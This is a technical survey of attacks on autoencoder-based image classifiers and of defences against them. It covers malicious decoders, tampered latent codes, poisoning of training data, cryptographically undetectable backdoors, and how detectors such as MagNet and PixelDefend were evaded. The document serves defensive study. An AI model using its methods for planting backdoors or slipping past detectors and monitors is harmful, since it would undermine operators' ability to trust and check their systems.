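An attacker who doesn't know how the classifier works can query it and use its outputs to build an attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A defender can watch for these queries, because a user who submits hundreds of near copies of one picture stands out. An attacker who already has a good surrogate model doesn't need to query the classifier. In either case, the defender has no clean original to compare with the final image.

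### Components inside the system

An attacker with access to the system's software can place an attack generator between the data and the classifier, where it alters every image that passes. It needs no queries while it runs, which Wang and colleagues consider important because repeated queries might alert the victim. A defender could compare the image entering the generator with the one leaving it, but only after learning that the generator is there.

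An attacker who replaces the decoder changes only the weights of a model that the operator installed and expects to find, and adds nothing to the system. Preparing the attack takes more work, because the attacker needs to know the length of the codes and have enough pairs of images and codes to calibrate the new decoder. But the new decoder can have the same architecture as the old one, so its file size and running time needn't change.

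Neither case fits fully into one category of NIST's taxonomy. The classifier receives an altered input, as in an evasion attack, but the attacker delivers that input by tampering with software. Vassilev and colleagues treat attacks on the platform that runs a model as a matter for traditional cybersecurity. A replaced decoder also resembles what they call model poisoning in the supply chain, where a supplier delivers a tampered model, but here the wrong answer comes from the classifier, which is intact. An organisation that divides its security work along these lines could overlook the attack, because the people testing the classifier would find nothing wrong with it and those securing the platform would see a decoder that still produces recognisable images.

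### Learned compression in front of the classifier

Replacing a decoder only works against a system that encodes and decodes its inputs. Such a system is plausible for photographs as well as sensor readings because of learned image compression, which uses neural networks in place of JPEG's fixed formulas. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* cites many learned codecs built on the VAE framework.

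Some researchers also recommend compression as a defence. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) explains that compressing and rebuilding an image can discard a small perturbation and other fine detail. JPEG does this even at a fairly high quality setting, and learned codecs leave fewer visible artefacts when they compress strongly. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines learned codecs as a defence against adaptive attacks. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues survey defences in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*. They include autoencoders that process an input before classification, and warn that such processing may remove information that matters. The defence also gives an attacker a decoder to replace, so an operator who adds one has to protect its weights as carefully as the classifier's.

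Compression can remove a perturbation only if the perturbation is already in the image when the encoder receives it. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, applied attacks directly to compressed representations and found them substantially more effective than pixel attacks with the same nominal budget. They argue that compression discards information and narrows the margins between classes, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the label. Changes of equal size in the two representations may alter the final image by different amounts, so the comparison needs some caution. Still, one reason to expect the result is that a perturbation added after encoding avoids the step that might have removed it.

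An attacker who can only alter the original image can still account for the codec. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* notes that attackers can compute gradients through both JPEG compression and the classifier, which produces perturbations that survive compression. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* considers a pipeline that compresses every image, which removes some faint backdoor triggers. One of its attacks restores these triggers by preserving more detail where they are, and another encodes the malicious information in the compressed file itself.

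### Codes altered in transit

An attacker who controls the channel between encoder and decoder can change the codes without altering either model. *LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) did this with a single fixed vector Δz, using a VAE with codes of 200 numbers and CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs labelled as smiling or not smiling. Subtracting Δz from a code was meant to put a smile on the decoded face, and adding it was meant to remove one.

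To find Δz, they minimised

L( C(D(z + Δz)), 1 − y ) + ‖Δz‖ₚ.

D is the decoder, C is the classifier's output between 0 and 1, and y is the original label, either 0 or 1. For faces labelled as not smiling, −Δz replaces Δz. The loss L is small when the classifier gives the opposite label, and the norm keeps the shift small. The latent space is close to linear, so the step from a serious face to a smiling one points in much the same direction for different people, and one vector can serve for nearly every face. The attacker computes this vector once and reuses it, as with a universal perturbation.

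Creswell and colleagues tested the results with a classifier that they hadn't used to find the shift. In the version that left the VAE's training unchanged and penalised the L2 norm, the classifier's average confidence was 0.98 for smiles that the attack had added and 0.79 for genuine smiles after ordinary reconstruction. It was 0.95 for faces from which the attack had removed a smile and 0.85 for reconstructed faces that had never had one. The altered faces were thus more typical of their new class than real ones, and Creswell and colleagues recognise that this could reveal the attack.

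A person would also see the smile in these images, so the classifier labels them correctly and they aren't adversarial examples. In the factory, the equivalent attack would make the decoder output an image of a sound part when the camera had photographed a cracked one. The operator would make the same wrong decision, but a detector that checks for a mismatch between the image and its label would find none.

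Creswell and colleagues state that the attacker needs only the codes and the classifier's output. This is doubtful, because minimising the loss normally requires gradients through the decoder and the classifier, and they don't explain how an attacker would manage without them. Estimating the gradients from many trial codes might work, but the attacker would then need to query both models. In two of the three versions they tested, the attacker also learned the shift while the VAE was still in training, which requires more access.

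A receiver can check the codes for values outside the usual range. If each entry follows a standard normal distribution, 99.5% of values lie between −2.807 and 2.807. Creswell and colleagues calculate that shifting an entry by 1 raises the chance that it falls outside this range from 0.5% to 4%. A shift of 2 raises it to about 20%, and a shift of 5 to 98%. Small shifts are therefore hard to detect in a single code, especially since even an unaltered code with 200 entries has, on average, one value outside the range. Penalising the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, concentrates the shift in a few entries, which makes those changes larger and easier to detect. By this test, only two of the versions with an L2 penalty were likely to escape detection.

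Ordinary message authentication can detect tampering with a latent code, as it can with any string of bits, though Creswell and colleagues write that methods for checking encodings for tampering are underdeveloped. The sender computes a short tag from the code and a secret key, and the receiver, who has the same key, computes the tag again. Any change in transit makes the tags differ. The method fails if the attacker has the key or alters the code before the sender computes the tag.

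An attacker may also aim to ruin the output. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) makes the same assumption about access but looks for small changes that make the decoder's output collapse, for example into an entirely black image. The attack would stop the factory's inspections, but somebody would soon notice.

### Training data altered by an autoencoder

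A supplier of training photographs can do harm without ever touching the finished system. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained an encoder-decoder network g to add a small perturbation to each training image. A classifier trained on the altered images then fails on clean ones. They choose g to maximise

Σ L( f*(x), y ), where f* is the classifier f that minimises Σ L( f(x + g(x)), y ).

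The first sum is the classifier's error on clean images. The second is its error on the altered images, which the person training the classifier is trying to reduce.

Every change to g leads to a different trained classifier, so solving the problem exactly would require retraining after each change. Feng and colleagues approximate the solution by training a stand-in classifier on the altured images and recording its weights at each step. They then go through the recorded weights in turn, compute how one training step on altered data would change the classifier, and adjust g so that this step leads to more errors on clean images. They repeat the procedure 500 times, starting each time with a fresh classifier. A tanh function at the end of g keeps every pixel's change within the budget ε.

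| Data set | Budget ε | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after altered training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.3% | 0.25% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.3% | 28.8% | 10% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% |

The classifiers seem to have learned the perturbations instead of the objects. When Feng and colleagues gave them only the perturbations generated for the test images, the classifiers predicted the right label 95% of the time on MNIST, 93% on ImageNet and 73% on CIFAR-10. Clean images don't contain these patterns, so the classifiers lose the information they rely on. This can't fully explain the 0.25% accuracy on MNIST, because a classifier with no useful information would still be right about one time in ten. The MNIST classifier must also have learned from the perturbations to associate genuine features with the wrong digits.

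A variant of the method controls which mistakes the classifier makes. Feng and colleagues used it to try to make a classifier read each MNIST digit as the next one up, and this worked for 79.7% of test images. The altered data also harmed other kinds of classifiers, including random forests and support vector machines, which aren't neural networks. This matters because the attacker doesn't know which kind of classifier the victim will train.

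The attacker must control most or all of the training images but doesn't need to control their labels. Feng and colleagues suggest that a data owner might use the attack, for example, to publish data for research without letting others build a useful product from it. In NIST's terms, it is a clean-label poisoning attack. The version that lowers overall accuracy affects availability, while the version that lets the attacker choose the model's mistakes affects integrity.

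Input screening can't catch this attack, because the finished classifier receives only clean images. Testing the classifier can catch it, but only with images from another source. If the factory set aside part of the altered collection for testing, those images would contain the same helpful patterns, and the classifier would probably score well. A few dozen new photographs from the factory's own camera would reveal the problem.

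### The case for simply changing the answer

The attacks that need control of a component face an obvious objection. It rests on four premises:

1. The attacker controls software that handles every image.
2. The same control lets them replace the image with one of a sound part, or replace the classifier's answer with "sound".
3. Either replacement works every time and requires no knowledge of the classifier.
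4. The defender is no more likely to notice a replacement than an adversarial image.

If all four are true, training a malicious decoder is wasted effort.

Wang and colleagues consider a cloud service in which a program on a client's computer sends images to a remote classifier. They accept that the attacker controls the client's software, but argue that other attacks are harder to make or easier to detect. Encryption protects the images and answers while they cross the network. If the attacker invented answers on the client's computer, anyone monitoring its network traffic could see that it had stopped sending images to the server. With a hostile generative model, the client still submits an image and the server still computes the answer. They add that the attacker doesn't have to inspect the images beforehand, and that the attack continues for as long as the model stays in place.

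Persistence isn't really a reason to use a generative model. A program that changed every answer to "sound" would last just as long, and its author wouldn't have to inspect any images either. The compromised software could also easily keep network traffic looking normal without a generative model, by sending the genuine image to the server, receiving the genuine answer and changing it before displaying it.

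The case for using a malicious decoder, instead of replacing the answer or the image, is stronger if someone might later review the records. Suppose an inspector investigates a cracked part that passed. If the attacker changed the answer on the client's side, the server's log still records "cracked". If they substituted another image, the stored picture shows the wrong part. If they used a malicious decoder, the stored picture shows the right part with its crack, but the log records "sound". Running the classifier again on that picture gives the same mistake, so the inspector would probably blame the classifier. However, the reconstruction must look normal, and the malicious decoder's CIFAR-10 images were blurred.

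The attacker may also have less control than the objection assumes. Someone who supplies only the decoder's weights can't alter the classifier's answer, because the decoder never handles it. They could retrain the decoder to produce an image of a sound part for every code, but the images would then be visibly wrong. If the server acts directly on the classifier's answer, such as by stopping the production line, an attacker on the client's side can't intercept it either.

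Despite these advantages, a malicious decoder is less reliable than changing the classifier's answer directly, which would always work. Without the classifier's parameters, a targeted malicious decoder succeeded on about 58% of CIFAR-10 images. Real attackers often prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation. This evidence comes from one product, and the attackers were outsiders.

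The objection therefore holds when nobody will look at the images again and the attacker can reach the answer. A malicious decoder makes more sense for an attacker who expects someone to review the images or who can change only the weights. Wang and colleagues give no example of such an attack in practice and leave testing it against a real service to future work.

### Inspecting the component

A defender can examine a suspect component directly, most simply with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The operator records the hash of the decoder's weights when approving them, and the server recomputes the hash and compares it with the record each time it loads the weights. A digital signature on the file also lets the operator confirm who supplied it. These checks reveal a replaced decoder even if it misbehaves on only one input in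 a million, as long as the attacker can't alter the stored hash or the program that compares it.

A hash doesn't help if the weights were malicious from the start. Wang and colleagues assume an insider who plants the model before the system is complete. A matching hash would then show only that nobody had changed the insider's version, and a valid signature only that it came from the insider's organisation.

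Another check is to decode the same code with a trusted copy of the decoder. The two images should be identical apart from small rounding errors, so any larger difference shows that the decoder in use has been altered. An operator could use the trusted copy for everything, but the comparison is more useful as an occasional test on a separate computer, where an attacker who has compromised the main server can't interfere. It won't reveal codes altered in transit, because both decoders receive the same altered code.

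The operator can also compare the classifier's labels before and after the component. If a photograph is labelled "cracked" before encoding and "sound" after decoding, the component has altered it in a way that changed the label. Ordinary compression changes some labels too, so the operator needs to know how often this normally happens.

A receiver who never sees the encoder's input can't make this comparison. They have only the code, which has lost detail and could have come from many slightly different photographs. They can turn it back into an image only by using the decoder, which is the component under suspicion. Wang and colleagues conclude that the comparison may not be possible in a sensor network, where the receiver gets only compressed data.

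The sender still has the originals, though, and could include a small random sample of them with the codes. If compression makes images 50 times smaller, sending one original for every 1,000 codes adds only 5% to the traffic. These samples would reveal both altered codes and a replaced decoder, as long as the attacker couldn't predict which images the sender would choose.

### Test images with known labels

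The operator can also run labelled images through the whole system. Suppose the honest system labels 80% of test images correctly, close to the minimum accuracy of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers. If the operator tests 20 images and raises an alarm when the system gets fewer than 10 right, the honest system would cause a false alarm about once in 1,800 tests. A system with a malicious decoder that misleads the classifier on 95% of inputs would get one image right on average, and its chance of getting 10 or more right, and so avoiding the alarm, is roughly one in 90 million.

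A less successful decoder is harder to detect with so few images. If the attack works 58% of the time, at most about 42% of the answers are correct, and the system could pass the same test about three times in ten. With 100 images and a pass mark of 60, false alarms and missed attacks would each happen less than once in 1,000 tests.

The decoder may instead alter only selected inputs. The backdoored image compressors in earlier research reconstructed images normally unless they contained a trigger. The table shows how likely a random set of test images is to include an affected one.

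| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 20 test images include one | Test images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | almost certain | 1 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | about 30,000 |

A test that includes an affected image may still miss the attack. A system with 80% accuracy makes about 60 ordinary mistakes on 299 images, and one more wouldn't stand out. The operator can reduce this problem by testing only with images that the system labelled correctly when they approved it, so that any new mistake needs an explanation. But the figures in the table assume that test images resemble ordinary inputs. If the decoder acts only on a pattern that the attacker adds to selected images, random testing will never include it. A decoder could also recognise a fixed set of test images and treat them normally, so the operator should keep changing them.

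However, a selective decoder is less useful to the attacker. If it needs a trigger, someone has to put one in the image, and in the factory that person would need access to the parts or the camera as well as to the decoder.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors can escape every practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

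A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered classifier from an unaltered one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor must therefore have almost no effect on ordinary data. A decoder that misleads on 95% of inputs could not meet this definition, but one that misleads only on selected inputs might.

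One construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key verifies them. The company adds a verification step to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. A valid signature changes the classifier's decision. Ordinary inputs have a negligible chance of containing one, and nobody can forge one without the secret key. The construction works with any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

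This protects the backdoor from someone who can only query the classifier. Someone who reads the classifier's code might notice the verification step, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrow class of models called random Fourier features, which have a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never trained. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the decision. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction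 for random networks with a different activation function, based on the assumed difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem.

In the hidden version, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can subtract the original to get the key and use the backdoor too. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

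The proofs are about classifiers, and the construction that survives full inspection doesn't cover deep networks trained by gradient descent, as VAEs are. The signature construction is more general because it runs beside the original model and doesn't depend on how that model works. A dishonest supplier could presumably attach it to a decoder, which would then pass tests on any number of images. Comparing its outputs with a trusted copy's on the same codes wouldn't help much either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone who can query both the original classifier and the altered one can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. By the same reasoning, the two decoders would differ only on inputs prepared with the secret key. If the altered decoder replaced an honest one, a hash could still reveal the change, because it depends on the file's contents and not on the model's outputs.

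*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who rely on poisoned training labels can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn to recognise them too. Experiments on four language models were consistent with the proof.

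The result assumes that the defender has access to the model, knows the training procedure and has already collected enough examples of triggers. It doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or manipulates the randomness of training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. The supplier of a finished decoder could use either method.

A user who can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it behaves exactly as before and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the classifier's outputs works better, and provably removes any backdoor that depends on a change much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes,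 and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

Users can also require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure correctly. For the backdoor hidden in random weights, the proof must also cover the random numbers, which the user could supply, for example. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself. This approach also works only if users already know which procedure to ask for, and many pay the supplier to decide that.

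## Screening by reconstruction error and likelihood

An operator who receives finished images from strangers has to judge each one on its own, and checking a component's weights doesn't help with that. One approach is to train a generative model on clean images and test how well each new image fits the model. Training needs no examples of attacks, so in principle the test could also catch attacks nobody has seen before.

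### The off-manifold argument

Written out in steps, the reasoning behind these tests is:

1. Natural inputs lie on or near a data manifold, a thin region of the space of possible inputs.
2. A generative model trained on natural inputs learns where this region lies.
3. Adversarial examples lie outside the region.
4. The model therefore reconstructs adversarial examples badly or gives them a low likelihood, so a threshold can separate them from natural inputs.

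Natural images fill only a small region of the input space, since choosing the 784 pixels of a digit image at random almost always gives static. But nobody knows exactly where that region ends. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), a defence built on this argument, approximates the region with standard data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. It could therefore flag an ordinary picture as an attack if the picture is unlike anything in those data sets.

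It is less clear that a generative model learns the region. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood (the probability density under the model) of photographs of house numbers, which it had not seen. They report bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

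| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the model gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. The gap on CIFAR-10 was about 1.07 bits per value, and each image has 3,072 values, so the likelihood of a typical house number was about 2 to the power of 3,300 times as high as that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that generates an image one pixel value at a time, behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than it gave house numbers.

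Images that vary less than the training images can get a high likelihood without resembling them. A standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions shows how this is possible. Its density is highest where every entry is zero, about e³⁹² times as high as at a typical draw. Yet almost no draw lands near that point, because the squared entries of a draw add up to about 784. For a simplified kind of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the means and variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the model. Their experiments used unfamiliar images rather than adversarial ones, but they show that a high likelihood doesn't prove that an image is normal.

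Meng and Chen define adversarial examples as misclassified inputs that don't occur naturally, which places them outside the region of natural inputs and excludes ordinary test errors. But a detector needs adversarial inputs to lie some distance from that region, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself, and an attacker who searches a VAE's latent space is trying to stay close to it.

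An input far from natural images doesn't always have a large reconstruction error, because an autoencoder with enough capacity could learn to copy anything, including a perturbation. The error indicates distance from natural images only if the autoencoder has to discard features that weren't in its training data.

### How MagNet works

MagNet passes each image x through an autoencoder trained on clean images and measures the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖, where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output. Meng and Chen use both the L1 and L2 norms because the L2 norm gives more weight to large changes in a few pixels.

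MagNet rejects any image whose reconstruction error is above a threshold. The defender sets the threshold by running clean images through the autoencoder and choosing the highest false-alarm rate they will accept. Meng and Chen chose 0.1% for each MNIST detector, or five of the 5,000 images they set aside for this purpose.

Some adversarial examples have small reconstruction errors, so MagNet can also compare the classifier's answers before and after reconstruction. If P and Q are the two lists of probabilities and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

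½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the answers are identical and grows as they differ.

When a classifier is very confident, its probabilities for an image and its reconstruction can be almost identical even if the logits differ. Suppose the logits are 30, 10 and 0 for the original image and 20, 10 and 0 for the reconstruction. The leading class gets a probability of almost exactly 1 both times, and the divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 for the original and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the reconstruction. The divergence rises to about 0.02, which is easier to distinguish from zero.

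If no detector rejects the image, MagNet gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original. This purification step is meant to remove perturbations too small for the detectors to flag.

Meng and Chen tested ten attack settings on each data set and counted MagNet as successful when it rejected an adversarial image or labelled it correctly. On MNIST, it succeeded on more than 99% of images from nine attacks and 92% from the other. On CIFAR-10, the success rates ranged from 76.3% to 100%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

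Several of these tests were easy. In two of the MNIST tests, the fast gradient sign method changed each pixel by at most 0.005 or 0.01, compared with the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had used. The undefended classifier labelled 96.8% and 91.1% of those images correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attacks were harder and reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. None of the ten attacks was designed to evade MagNet.

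The design and training of the CIFAR-10 autoencoder also did little to make it learn a thin region. Its hidden layers keep the image's full resolution and hold as many numbers as the image, so the architecture doesn't force it to compress. Only training on noisy images discourages it from copying its input. It may have learned to remove faint noise without learning much about what animals and vehicles look like.

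### Why MagNet fails

Meng and Chen knew that MagNet couldn't withstand an attacker who had all its parameters. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack through their purifying autoencoder, every resulting image fooled MagNet. So that an attacker wouldn't know which autoencoder to target, they trained eight to differ from each other and picked one at random for each image. An attack built against one autoencoder then left accuracy at about 81%.

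That figure is weak evidence of how MagNet would perform against a determined attacker, because this attacker prepared for only one of the eight autoencoders and stopped as soon as the image crossed the decision boundary. Accuracy was almost zero when MagNet happened to pick that autoencoder and about 92% when it picked another, which averages to roughly 81% over the eight.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked MagNet without using its autoencoders' parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own as substitutes, then searched for small changes to an image that misled the classifier whichever of the 32 reconstructed the image, while keeping the detectors' scores below their thresholds. MagNet's autoencoders had learned a similar task from similar data, so the altered images usually evaded MagNet too.

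| Data set | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 change, no defence | Mean L2 change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker had to increase the root-mean-square change from about 1.4 to 2.1 brightness steps out of 255 to get past MagNet. A person would be unlikely to notice either change.

Carlini and Wagner also defeated APE-GAN, which purifies images with a network trained as part of a GAN. On their adversarial examples, purification increased the average distance to the original image from 4.3 to 5.8. The network was trained to remove adversarial perturbations, but it strengthened these, making faint lines in the adversarial image more pronounced.

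An attacker may not need to know about MagNet to defeat it. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built attacks on undefended classifiers and penalised the L1 norm of the change, which tends to concentrate it in fewer pixels. These images easily got past MagNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. MagNet's good results against unknown attacks therefore depended partly on which attacks Meng and Chen had tried.

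### Autoencoders trained to match predictions

MagNet compares the classifier's answers before and after reconstruction, but its autoencoder learns only to reproduce pixels. It may spend much of its capacity on backgrounds that don't affect the classifier. An approach from 2020 trains the autoencoder on the comparison itself. The classifier f stays fixed, and the autoencoder learns to minimise

KL( f(x) ‖ f(ae(x)) )

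over clean images. It thus learns to preserve the features that lead the classifier to its answer, but has no reason to preserve adversarial patterns, which don't appear in the training images.

The same quantity, the KL divergence between the classifier's output probabilities before and after reconstruction, then serves as the detector's score. Suppose a two-class classifier's probabilities for a clean image are 0.90 and 0.10 before reconstruction and 0.88 and 0.12 after it. The score is about 0.002. For an adversarial image, the probabilities might be 0.10 and 0.90 before reconstruction and 0.80 and 0.20 after it, for a score of about 1.15. The defender can reject an image with a high score or use the classifier's prediction for its reconstruction instead.

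Comparing the classifier's outputs on an image and its reconstruction can reveal an attack only if the reconstruction changes the output. If an adversarial image came from a decoder like the defender's, the autoencoder might reproduce it almost exactly, including the features that mislead the classifier. The classifier would then misclassify both images in the same way, and the score would be close to zero. An attacker who has a copy of the autoencoder can also try to keep the score low, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's detectors.

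### Testing the likelihood directly

Other defences estimate how likely an image is without reconstructing it. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) uses PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from those before it, row by row. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of all the values gives the likelihood of the image.

PixelDefend's detector compares this likelihood with those of the N training images. If T of them are no more likely than the new image, the test gives

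p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

With 50,000 training images, an image that is at least as likely as only 499 of them gets a p-value of about 0.01. A defender who flags images at or below that value should flag about 1% of ordinary images, if the model assigns new images likelihoods similar to those of its training images. On CIFAR-10, the p-values of clean test images were close to what we would expect under this condition.

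Most adversarial images with changes of up to 8/255 had a lower likelihood than clean ones. The test worked best on larger perturbations and less well on attacks designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. It also gave low p-values to images with random noise, although the noise reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%. It therefore detects unusual pixel patterns, whether or not they mislead the classifier. Song and colleagues add that PixelCNN readily reveals changes that make an image less likely, but not changes that make it more likely.

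PixelDefend can also purify an image by changing each pixel in order to the most probable value within a fixed range. Against the strongest attack at 8/255, this raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 46%. Song and colleagues thought it would be hard to attack the purifier and classifier together, because useful gradients vanished in the purifier. Their own attempt took about ten hours for 100 images and failed.

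In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) nevertheless reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9% at the same budget. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more protection than the training alone. The 9% is accuracy after purification, so it doesn't show how many of the adversarial images the likelihood test would have flagged.

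A separate density model may also rely on different features from the classifier. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) used one model both to classify images and to detect adversarial ones. Their deep Bayes classifier uses a VAE to estimate log p(x, y), the log-probability of image x together with label y, for every possible label, and returns the label with the highest value. If it labels a picture of a cat as a dog, that value should be unusually low, because the picture doesn't look like the dogs in the training data.

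Li and colleagues tested three ways of rejecting an image:

- its overall likelihood, log p(x), is too low
- its likelihood together with the predicted label is too low
- its class probabilities differ too much from the average for the predicted class.

Each threshold was set to flag 5% of clean training images. On MNIST, the tests detected fast gradient sign method attacks with budgets of 0.3 or more, but changes that large are easy to see. On photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, the two likelihood tests failed even at a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), where the changes were visible and most attacks succeeded.

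The attacks in these tests used the classifier's gradients but ignored the detector. Li and colleagues also tried attacking both, which lowered the detection rate but raised the classifier's accuracy. This result is encouraging, but the purely generative classifiers were less than 50% accurate on the full CIFAR-10. Combining them with features from an ordinary classifier brought accuracy to about 90% and improved detection.

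One suggested response to the findings of Nalisnick and colleagues is to add a second threshold that rejects images whose likelihood is too high, though testing it has been left to future work. Similarly, rejecting images whose reconstruction error is too low would help detect those made by a decoder.

### Images that reconstruct too well

If the defender's decoder generated an image, at least one code reproduces it exactly, and the encoder only has to find that code or one close to it. Most photographs have no such code, so the VAE loses some of their detail. An adversarial image from the decoder may therefore have a smaller reconstruction error than a clean photograph, contrary to the off-manifold argument.

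The numbers in this example are invented. A defender measures reconstruction error as the root-mean-square difference between a photograph and its reconstruction, in brightness steps, and finds that almost all clean photographs score between 9 and 15. An attacker takes a photograph that scores 12 and adds a perturbation with a root-mean-square size of 10 steps, which the VAE discards. If the perturbation is unrelated to the VAE's ordinary error, the new error is √(12² + 10²), or 15.6, which is just above the clean range. With a perturbation of 6 steps, the error is 13.4, which is within the range.

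| Image | Error | Flag above 15 | Flag below 9 or above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 12 | passes | passes |
| With a gradient perturbation of 10 steps | 15.6 | flagged | flagged |
| With a gradient perturbation of 6 steps | 13.4 | passes | passes |
| Adversarial image from the VAE's decoder | 4 | passes | flagged |
| Harmless photograph processed by the same VAE | 4 | passes | flagged |

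If the detector flags only images with high reconstruction error, the decoded adversarial image looks safer than the clean photograph. Adding a second threshold to flag very low error catches the adversarial image, but also catches the harmless photograph that went through the same VAE. The two images have the same error because the same decoder produced them, and that error gives no information about whether the classifier is right.

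A decoder trace is evidence that a decoder processed the image, not that anyone intended to mislead a classifier. Suppose 10,000 people upload one image each. A VAE processed 500 of these images for harmless reasons, such as editing or compression, and was used to make another 10 adversarial. Even a detector that finds every decoder trace without error would flag all 510 images, and only about 2% of them would be adversarial.

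The lower threshold is useless in a system like the factory's, where every image reaches the classifier through a decoder. The defender would have to either flag every image or set the thresholds using decoded images, in which case the trace would count as normal. A malicious decoder's output might still stand out if adversarial training changed the decoder's weights enough. An attacker outside the system could also use a different generative model, whose images the defender's VAE might reconstruct no better than photographs.

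### Detectors of AI-generated images

Some detectors use reconstruction error to find images made by AI. A latent diffusion model produces its final image with its VAE's decoder, so the same VAE can usually reconstruct that image well. AEROBLADE, published in 2024, passes an image through the VAE once and uses LPIPS to measure how different the result looks from the original. A low value suggests that the model made the image. With several VAEs, the detector uses the lowest error, so it can cover several image generators without training.

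A plain background is easy to reconstruct whether the image is real or generated. To reduce this bias, a detector called HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy, which leaves mainly the error in fine detail. RDD builds on HFI by also comparing the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated images harder to reconstruct but has little effect on real ones.

Other detectors use the diffusion model as well as its VAE, and train a classifier on the reconstruction errors. DIRE uses the diffusion model to turn the image into noise, regenerates the image from that noise and examines the pixel differences between the original and the regenerated version. LaRE² adds noise to the image's latent code and measures how accurately the diffusion model predicts that noise.

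These detectors could presumably flag Latent Transfer Attack's images because the images come straight from the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the same reason, they would also flag the same photographs if these had only been encoded and decoded, without any attack.

### Two attacks on these detectors

An attacker who wants a generated image to pass as real has to make it harder to reconstruct. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. One moves the image's latent code as far as possible from its original position, and the other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction. Neither needs access to the detector, because both attack the VAE it relies on. Ricker and Fischer also helped create AEROBLADE.

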